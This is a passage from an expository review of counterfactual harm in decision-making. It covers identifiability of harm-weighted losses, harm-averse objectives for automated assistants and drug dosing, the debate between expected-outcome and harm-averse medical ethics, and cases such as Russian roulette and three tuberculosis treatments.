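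They prove that unconfounded data identify the difference in average loss between any two policies, in any population, if and only if the loss is additive. A loss is additive if we can write it as a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and just one potential outcome, plus a term that the decision does not affect. We can estimate the average of each term that depends on the decision from the people who got the corresponding action, without knowing what would have happened to them under a different one.

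We can check the $\lambda$ rule against this condition using the four response types. Treating is worth 1 for a helped person, $-(1+\lambda)$ for a harmed person, and 0 for the two types whose outcome is the same either way. If the loss were additive, the values for "helped" and "harmed" would have to add up to the same total as the other two, because each pair of types contains one good and one bad outcome under each action. That requires

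$$1-(1+\lambda) = 0,$$

which is true only if $\lambda = 0$. Any extra weight on harm makes the score unidentifiable.

Koch and Imai also prove that when there are only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on what actually happens. For a yes-or-no decision, a score that trial data can identify therefore cannot give harm extra weight.

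With three or more actions, additive losses can express something new. In Koch and Imai's bail example, a judge can release a person, require supervision such as an electronic monitor, or detain them. The loss can penalize detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision, because that penalty depends on only one potential outcome, the one under supervision.

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a crime and 3 for detention, plus another 3 if the detention is unnecessary. In each of two towns, half of the arrestees would commit a crime if released and none would if detained. Under supervision, 90% would commit no crime in the first town and 60% in the second.

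| | Loss from releasing everyone | Loss from detaining everyone |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 5 | 5.7 |
| Second town | 5 | 4.8 |

Detention is worse than release in the first town and better in the second. No ordinary loss could give this result, because the two towns have identical outcomes under both of these actions. Koch and Imai describe this as a difference in difficulty, since an additive loss can give more credit for a good decision when few of the alternatives would have worked.

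An additive loss can't include an extra penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes.

The one exception is when outcomes are either good or bad and monotonicity holds. Every loss is then additive, because at least one response type no longer exists. But with two actions, the missing type is the people the treatment harms, so the extra weight applies to no one.

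The theorem concerns exact scores, but a decision may not require one. In the 49% and 21% trial, the bounds justified treatment for anyone with a harm aversion below 1.33, even though the data did not identify $P(H)$.

### Harm aversion is not risk aversion

Richens and colleagues compare three automated assistants to show how a harm-averse objective behaves. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, give or take \$100. Each assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80.

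An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost \$100, she now loses \$2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variation in the return, never makes the clever trade, even though it can only help her. The trade doesn't change the variation, and the penalty includes market swings that would have happened anyway. With a large enough penalty, this assistant cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it never lowers her expected return. It makes the clever trade if it is harm-averse enough.

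In this example, an assistant would refuse to multiply the investment by 20 only if its harm aversion $\lambda$ were above about 12. Doing so raises the expected return to \$2,000 and causes an expected harm of about \$158, so an assistant with $\lambda = 2$ would still take the gamble. A harm aversion that seems strict for a drug can be very permissive when the possible gains are large.

### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

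Richens and colleagues prove that adjusting an objective without using counterfactuals, for instance by penalizing deaths after a dangerous treatment, can't make a system behave well in every environment. They call an objective factual if it is the average of a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Most machine learning uses factual objectives, including rewards based on human feedback.

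An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. A theorem shows that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions will make a strictly harmful action rank first or tie for first, even if the system is fully retrained on data from the changed environment. But if actions are ranked by expected utility minus $\lambda$ times expected harm, a strictly harmful action never ranks first or ties for first for any $\lambda$ above zero.

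The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. For any two of these three actions, the best outcome under one must be better for the person than the worst outcome under the other. This condition is mild. It would fail for a patient who would rather die with treatment than survive without it.

The two treatments with 80% survival show why the theorem holds. Treatment 1 kills nobody and treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so a designer adds a penalty for deaths after treatment 2. If the treatments swapped properties, so that treatment 1 killed 20% of patients and treatment 2 killed nobody, both survival rates would still be 80% and the data would look the same. The system would therefore keep choosing treatment 1, even though it would now be the wrong choice.

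But a harm-averse system could not detect the swap from the same data either. Richens and colleagues assume that the system knows the correct causal model, with no hidden common causes of actions and outcomes. A system with only outcome data would have to rely on bounds, which would be identical for the two treatments. The theorem shows that a factual objective is not enough, but a counterfactual one helps only if the system also has the necessary causal knowledge.

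The theorem also does not establish how likely the dangerous changes are. A system that maximizes the person's own utility can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie for the highest expected utility, since no alternative can have a higher expected utility than the action it chose. Exact ties are rare, so near-ties matter more in practice.

### Choosing a drug dose

Near-ties are common when choosing a dose, because a slightly smaller dose often works almost as well. Richens and colleagues used a published model, based on a meta-analysis of randomized trials, that predicts how much each daily dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole reduces a patient's symptoms. They measured harm relative to taking none of the drug.

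The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a lower dose could halve expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the effect, or cut it by 90% while giving up 2%.

These harm figures depend on the model as well as the trials. The model assumes that a patient's random variation in symptoms is the same at every dose. Under this assumption, the variation cancels out when we compare two doses, and only differences in how patients respond to the drug can cause harm. We can't check this assumption with any trial, and a different one could fit the same data but give very different amounts of harm.

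Richens and colleagues also used the dosing model to show how a factual objective can go wrong even without a tie. In the original model, symptoms vary more at higher doses, so a risk-averse objective chooses lower doses. They then changed the model so that untreated patients' symptoms vary a lot and the drug reduces this variation. The risk-averse objective now chose a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect.

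### When the person who decides also takes the blame

The extra weight on harm has so far reflected concern for the people affected, but it can also come from the decision-maker's fear of blame. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) begins with the self-driving taxis that Cruise ran in San Francisco. In September 2023, a report found that the taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi, which dragged them about 20 feet, a mistake a human driver would probably not have made. California suspended the company's license, although the accident did not contradict the safety figures.

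Lehner and Yeo then work through an invented example of a clinic considering AI to help read cancer scans. One patient in five has cancer. With AI, the clinic's doctors correctly identify 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. Working alone, they correctly identify 72.5% and 77.5%. The clinic values a correct cancer diagnosis at 2, a correct all-clear at 1, a false alarm at −1 and a missed cancer at −10. The average value per patient is 0.40 with AI and 0.18 without it.

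The clinic also faces consequences if a later review finds that the AI changed a diagnosis.

| What the AI changed | Share of patients | Chance that someone finds out | Value to the clinic if they do | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor misses a cancer they would have found | 1% | 80% | −30 | −0.240 |
| Doctor finds a cancer they would have missed | 2.5% | 1% | +5 | +0.001 |
| Doctor raises a false alarm they would have avoided | 7% | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
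| Doctor avoids a false alarm they would have raised | 9% | 1% | +5 | +0.005 |

These consequences lower the average for using AI from 0.40 to about 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 for working without it. The clinic would do better without the AI, even though patients would get more accurate diagnoses with it.

Almost all the loss comes from the first row. The AI leads doctors to find 2.5 cancers for every one it makes them miss, but a missed cancer usually triggers a review and a correct diagnosis almost never does. Lehner and Yeo add that hindsight can make this worse, because doctors who look back at a missed cancer may wrongly believe they would have caught it on their own.

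Lehner and Yeo stress that the numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of discovering an AI-caused miss were 70% instead of 80%, using the AI would be the slightly better choice.

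## Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions

Giving harm extra weight can mean withholding a drug that would raise the survival rate. Some statisticians think this is always a mistake and that a doctor should choose the action with the better expected result. Mueller and Pearl think that a doctor who ignores $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ can miss harm that matters to her patients.

### The case for expected results

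Dawid and Senn call the use of $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". If 49% of similar patients survive with a drug and 21% survive without it, Dawid and Senn would treat all the patients, because no other rule using the same information can save more. A rule that balances benefit against harm may give the same advice. If its advice differs, more patients die, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call that ethical.

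In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug would save 49% of the men and kill 21%. A doctor who requires three men helped for every man harmed would withhold the drug from all of them, and 21% would survive instead of 49%.

The same argument applies when doses are scarce. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two equal groups. The drug would save 49% of the first group and kill 21%. It would save 30% of the second group and kill nobody. Ranking the groups by $P(B)$ alone puts the first group ahead, but treating the second leaves two more people alive per hundred.

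This ethical objection depends on counting all deaths equally, which is the point in dispute. People who give harm extra weight know that doing so can lead to more deaths overall. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) mention one reason to accept this, which is that changing who lives and who dies to save more people can reduce people's control over their own lives. They also suggest that "first, do no harm" might be worth keeping as a general principle even if it sometimes leads to a bad decision, much as we enforce laws that are occasionally unjust. Neither reason determines how large the extra weight should be.

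Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist. They think a patient can have a definite outcome under a treatment she never gets only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future. Even then, a doctor would have to decide using the information available, and they see no benefit in imagining what the doctor could do with more information.

### What "do no harm" means

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer another definition of harm. Let $U_1$ and $U_0$ be the utilities a person would have with and without the treatment. For a patient with relevant characteristics $x$, the treatment does interventionist harm if

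$$\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid X=x] < \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid X=x].$$

The relevant characteristics are those measured before treatment for which the doctor knows which action works better on average among people who share them. When the outcome is either good or bad, a treatment does interventionist harm if its average effect is negative among people who share the patient's relevant characteristics. A trial can measure this because the definition doesn't compare the same person's outcomes with and without the treatment.

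Interventionist harm depends on what the doctor knows. In an earlier example, a drug raised survival overall but lowered it among carriers of a gene variant. Giving the drug to a carrier does no interventionist harm before anyone can test for the variant, but does harm in this sense after a test, even though the drug's effect on the carrier is the same in both cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues linked the Hippocratic maxim to a utility function that weighs harm more than benefit. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a doctor saves one life either by withholding a drug from someone it would kill or by giving it to someone it would save. Withholding the drug can count for more only if killing is worse than failing to save, and they doubt medical ethics applies the maxim this way when outcomes are uncertain. They cite a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who say that the duty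 to avoid harm includes a duty not to impose risks of harm, and that doctors meet it by following a standard of due care.

Due care often allows more than one treatment, because trials have found them about equally good. A doctor who chooses one may cause a death that another would have prevented, but she has still taken due care. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that the maxim can't simply mean "avoid counterfactual harm".

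This shows that medicine tolerates some counterfactual harm, at least when nobody can predict it. It doesn't show that doctors would ignore $P(H)$ if they knew it, since $P(H)$ usually can't be determined from the trials behind these standards. Richens and colleagues claim that doctors prefer a treatment that kills nobody to an equally effective one that kills some patients, which suggests that doctors do give weight to counterfactual harm. The maxim is consistent with both definitions.

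The law can also be read both ways. US malpractice cases ask whether a bad outcome would have occurred "but for" the doctor's action, which sounds counterfactual. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, on one interpretation, liability requires certainty. If a patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it, the two survival rates are 0% and 100%, and there is no need to reason about response types. But if a court asks only whether the treatment more likely than not caused the death, the answer depends on the probability of necessity, which the two survival rates usually don't determine.

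Sarvet and Stensrud also object on practical grounds that nobody can check afterward how many people a policy harmed, because a patient's response type is never known, whereas survivors can be counted. Writing the policy in terms of the upper bound on $P(H)$ partly solves this, since the bound depends only on success rates that an auditor can estimate. But when the bounds don't settle a decision, the analyst must still choose between methods such as minimizing regret and guarding against the worst case. Two analysts with the same unlimited data can therefore give different advice, a problem that doesn't arise with interventionist harm.

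### Can averages miss harm?

Mueller and Pearl replied that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies" (quoted in Sarvet and Stensrud's 2024 *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*). As evidence, they again used the example of the men, where only the records of the men's own choices show that the drug kills some of them. They also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help people solve problems about real quantities.

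Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records. An interventionist can also use them by treating a man's own choice as one of his characteristics. The drug's average effect is then +70 points among men who would choose to take it and −70 points among those who would avoid it. This analysis also detects harm and shows which men should not be given the drug.

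They prove that this agreement holds whenever there are two actions and outcomes are either good or bad. With data from a trial alone, the lower bound on $P(H)$ is above zero if and only if the average effect is negative. With data from a trial and records, it is above zero if and only if the average effect is negative among the people who would choose the treatment or among those who would not.

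This is because the lower bound averages over takers and non-takers, and a group adds to it only if the treatment makes that group do worse on average.

When a trial is combined with records, the result depends on the usual assumptions that the trial assigns treatment at random, that a treatment leads to the same outcome whether a person chooses it or is assigned it, and that trial participants have the same mix of potential outcomes and intentions as everyone else. It also assumes that people outside the trial get the treatment they intend to get.

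Dawid and Senn find it especially implausible that participants match everyone else. Mueller and Pearl's analysis also depends on this assumption, so doubting it is not a reason to prefer either side.

The agreement can fail if outcomes come in degrees. The treatment in the earlier example raised the average score but lowered the scores of 20% of people. It causes no interventionist harm, yet a trial by itself reveals the counterfactual harm.

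The theorem is also limited to whether the data prove that some harm exists. If a doctor can't find out what a man would choose, Dawid and Senn would still give him the drug, and a sufficiently harm-averse doctor would still refuse. This setting is controversial, so it falls outside Sarvet and Stensrud's claim that the two sides will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings".

The disagreement disappears if the doctor can ask patients whether they would choose to take the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that if the data determine the exact value of $P(H)$ and it is positive, then among takers, and separately among non-takers, the treatment either harms nobody or helps nobody. The patient's answer therefore settles the decision, whatever weight the doctor gives to harm.

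### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil test the extra weight on harm with a case where the right answer is obvious. A person has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but may switch to a seven-chamber gun, and each gun holds one bullet. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. The two spins are independent, and a life lost because of the switch counts twice as much as a life saved, so $\lambda = 1$.

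| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| dies | dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| lives | dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| **Average** | | | **−1/21** |

The rule requires keeping the more dangerous gun for any $\lambda$ of 0.2 or more, so doubling the weight of harm is more than enough to produce this result.

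Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to treating the outcome of a future spin as a fixed fact about the player. They propose treating potential outcomes as random instead. We then calculate each person's chance of survival with each gun before giving extra weight to losses. Switching raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. At half weight, this gain is worth +1/84, and nobody's chance falls, so the rule now recommends switching.

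Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote always works except in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one always works except in the 1/7 who have a second, unrelated condition. The doctor can give only one antidote and can't test for either condition. All the probabilities are the same as in the roulette table, but now 5/42 of patients have only the second condition, so the old antidote would save them and the new one would not. Someone who gives extra weight to harm can reasonably refuse to switch here, so Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the value at −1/21.

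A third case is harder to classify. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it could arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. As in the snakebite case, each customer's outcome is fixed, but the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random. The right model therefore depends on why the decision-maker cares about harm.

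Many treatments mix luck with lasting differences between people. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a new headache drug that helps some people with migraines but works less well for other headaches. Here are invented figures for two equal groups:

| | Relief with old drug | Relief with new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0% | 30% |
| Other headaches | 80% | 60% |
| **Everyone** | **40%** | **45%** |

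If each person's chance of relief is the same as their group's, the migraine group's gain adds 15 points to the overall rate and the other group's loss subtracts 10. The new drug is better on average, but at $\lambda = 1$ the loss counts as 20 points, so the rule selects the old drug. If we treated each person's two outcomes as separate fixed facts, unrelated within each group, $P(H)$ would be 16%, because it would include people with other headaches who had worse luck with the new drug.

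Modeling potential outcomes as random avoids the roulette problem for harm aversion, but it doesn't make harm easier to measure. A trial of the two guns and a trial of the two antidotes would give the same survival rates, so an analyst needs to know how the treatment works to tell the cases apart.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also bring the two definitions of harm much closer together. They compare a patient's own chances under the two actions, given everything about her, including unrecorded facts, while interventionist harm compares the average chances of people who share her known characteristics.

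Watson and Beckers instead keep bad luck in $P(H)$ but suggest choosing a lower $\lambda$, using the $P(H)$ of a treatment that does nothing as a reference. For example, swapping the six-chamber gun for an identical one would "harm" 13.9% of players, because that is the chance of surviving one spin and dying on another. Switching to a seven-chamber gun harms 11.9%, fewer than switching to an identical gun.

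### Counterfactuals without determinism

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) offers a compromise on whether potential outcomes exist. Beckers agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume every random event has a hidden cause that would make it predictable, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactual probabilities can still have a clear meaning.

The proposal applies to causal models that contain only real features of the world and include every cause of the outcome. Once those causes are fixed, any remaining variation is pure chance, so a person's outcomes under two actions are independent. Beckers points out that Dawid suggested the same independence assumption in 2000.

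In the roulette case, this gives a $P(H)$ of 5/42 without assuming that the result of a spin exists before anyone spins. Such probabilities are rarely available in medicine, because nobody can list every cause of a patient's survival. Beckers expects the approach to be most useful for systems people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI systems. The compromise answers the objection that $P(H)$ is meaningless, but it doesn't settle how much weight $P(H)$ should have. Gelman and Mikhaeil's example suggests that harm from pure luck should have no extra weight.

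### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud found a different problem that arises when there are more than two options and outcomes come in degrees. In their invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an inactive infection that can become active and kill. Strong antibiotics cause nausea, and half the patients don't take them properly and develop a highly resistant form of the disease. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but usually fail, leaving a less resistant form.

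| Outcome | Score | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | – | – |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 3 | – | – | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | – | – |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | – | – | 1/6 |
| **Expected score** | | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

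Strong antibiotics leave half of all patients with extensive resistance. Compared with no treatment, this outcome is worse for patients who would have stayed latent and better for those who would have died. Up to a sixth of all patients could be in the second group, so strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and help the rest.

Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones harm patients whom strong ones would have cured but who instead have multidrug-resistant disease. Strong antibiotics cure half of all patients, and at most a sixth of all patients get the even better cure from weak ones, so the share harmed is again between a third and a half.

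Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients. Without treatment, the disease would have stayed latent in five sixths of patients. The patients in this group whom weak antibiotics fully cure make up at most a sixth of all patients, and the rest of the group end up with resistant disease.

A doctor who switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Compared with doing nothing, weak antibiotics harm at least twice as many patients as they help. This can happen even when each switch helps more patients than it harms. If each patient's outcomes under the three options are unrelated, each switch helps 58% of patients and harms 42%, but weak antibiotics harm 69% compared with no treatment.

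This happens because the doctor counts people and ignores how much they gain or lose. Saving someone from death counts the same as sparing someone nausea. In each of the first two switches, the patients who do worse drop two points on the scale, while most or all of those who do better gain only one. In the direct comparison between weak antibiotics and no treatment, those who do worse drop one point and those who do better gain at least two.

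Requiring more people helped for each person harmed does not solve the problem in general. With unrelated outcomes, the doctor could still switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones and back to no treatment, for any $\lambda$ below 0.4. Stricter rules still allow longer cycles. Suppose there are five equal groups and five outcome levels, and each switch moves four groups up one level and drops the fifth from the top to the bottom. Every switch helps four people for each one it harms, so it passes the rule at $\lambda = 2$, but after five switches everyone is back where they started.

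### Weighing the size of gains and losses

Sawant and Stensrud don't test whether a measure that accounts for size would escape the circle. Richens and colleagues' measure does, since it adds up the utility each person loses. Using the scores from 1 to 6 as utilities gives these results:

| Switch | Share of patients harmed | Expected harm, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 33% to 50% | 0.67 to 1.00 |
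| Strong to weak antibiotics | 33% to 50% | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 67% to 83% | 0.67 to 0.83 |

The last switch harms the most people, but its expected harm is no larger than the other switches' could be. In every row, expected benefit equals expected harm because all three options have an expected score of 3.5. If benefit and harm get equal weight, the options therefore tie and there is no circle.

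With extra weight on harm, the rule accepts a switch only if the gain in expected utility exceeds $\lambda$ times the expected harm. Every accepted switch therefore raises expected utility, so a series of accepted switches can never return to its starting point.

The rule also accepts a direct switch from A to C whenever it accepts the switches from A to B and from B to C. The gain in expected utility from A to C is the sum of the gains from the two steps. The expected harm is at most the sum of the two harms, since nobody can lose more in the direct switch than in the two steps combined.

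In the tuberculosis example, no switch passes for any $\lambda$ above zero, because none raises expected utility. Hospitals that started with different standard treatments would therefore each keep their own. Using a single fixed default would give a complete ranking, but that ranking would also depend on the default. If outcomes are unrelated and the default is no treatment, weak antibiotics rank above strong ones because their expected harm is 0.69 points, compared with 0.83. If the default is strong antibiotics, they come first and the other two options tie.

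Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities instead. This always ranks the options consistently, but the ranking depends heavily on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, with an average of 6, and no treatment comes last, with 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first, with 6.7, and strong antibiotics come last, with 5. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud say that for any ranking of the three options, some scale that keeps this order will produce it. Whichever definition of harm people use, someone has to decide how bad each outcome is.

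### Deciding without knowing $P(H)$

Dawid and Senn object that nobody can know $P(H)$. Watson and Beckers's point that a low enough upper bound on $P(H)$ can justify treatment is a more direct answer to this objection. They explicitly set aside the ethical objection.

Dawid and Senn could accept this and still see no use for the bound. The harm-averse rule recommends treatment only when the average effect is positive, and they would then treat anyway. Bounding $P(H)$ reassures someone who already gives harm extra weight, but that weight can change a decision only by blocking a treatment or breaking a tie.

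### Where the two sides act alike

For good-or-bad outcomes, we can set out what each side would do, given the same information about the patient:

| What the data show | Following expected results | Giving harm extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negative average effect | don't treat | don't treat |
| Positive average effect, harm low enough | treat | treat |
| Positive average effect, harm too high | treat | don't treat |
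| Positive average effect, bounds leave the matter open | treat | depends on how the doctor handles uncertainty |
| Two treatments with the same success rate | either one | the less harmful one, if anyone can tell which it is |

In the third row, refusing treatment reduces the number of good outcomes by the average effect, which is 28 per hundred patients in the trial with rates of 49% and 21%. In the last row, choosing the less harmful treatment doesn't worsen the average outcome, so Dawid and Senn's ethical objection doesn't apply, though their objection about knowledge still does.

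Better information about patients can remove the conflict. In the gene-variant example, if a test for the variant were available, both sides would give the drug only to non-carriers. Then 64% of patients would survive, more than under either side's choice without the test.
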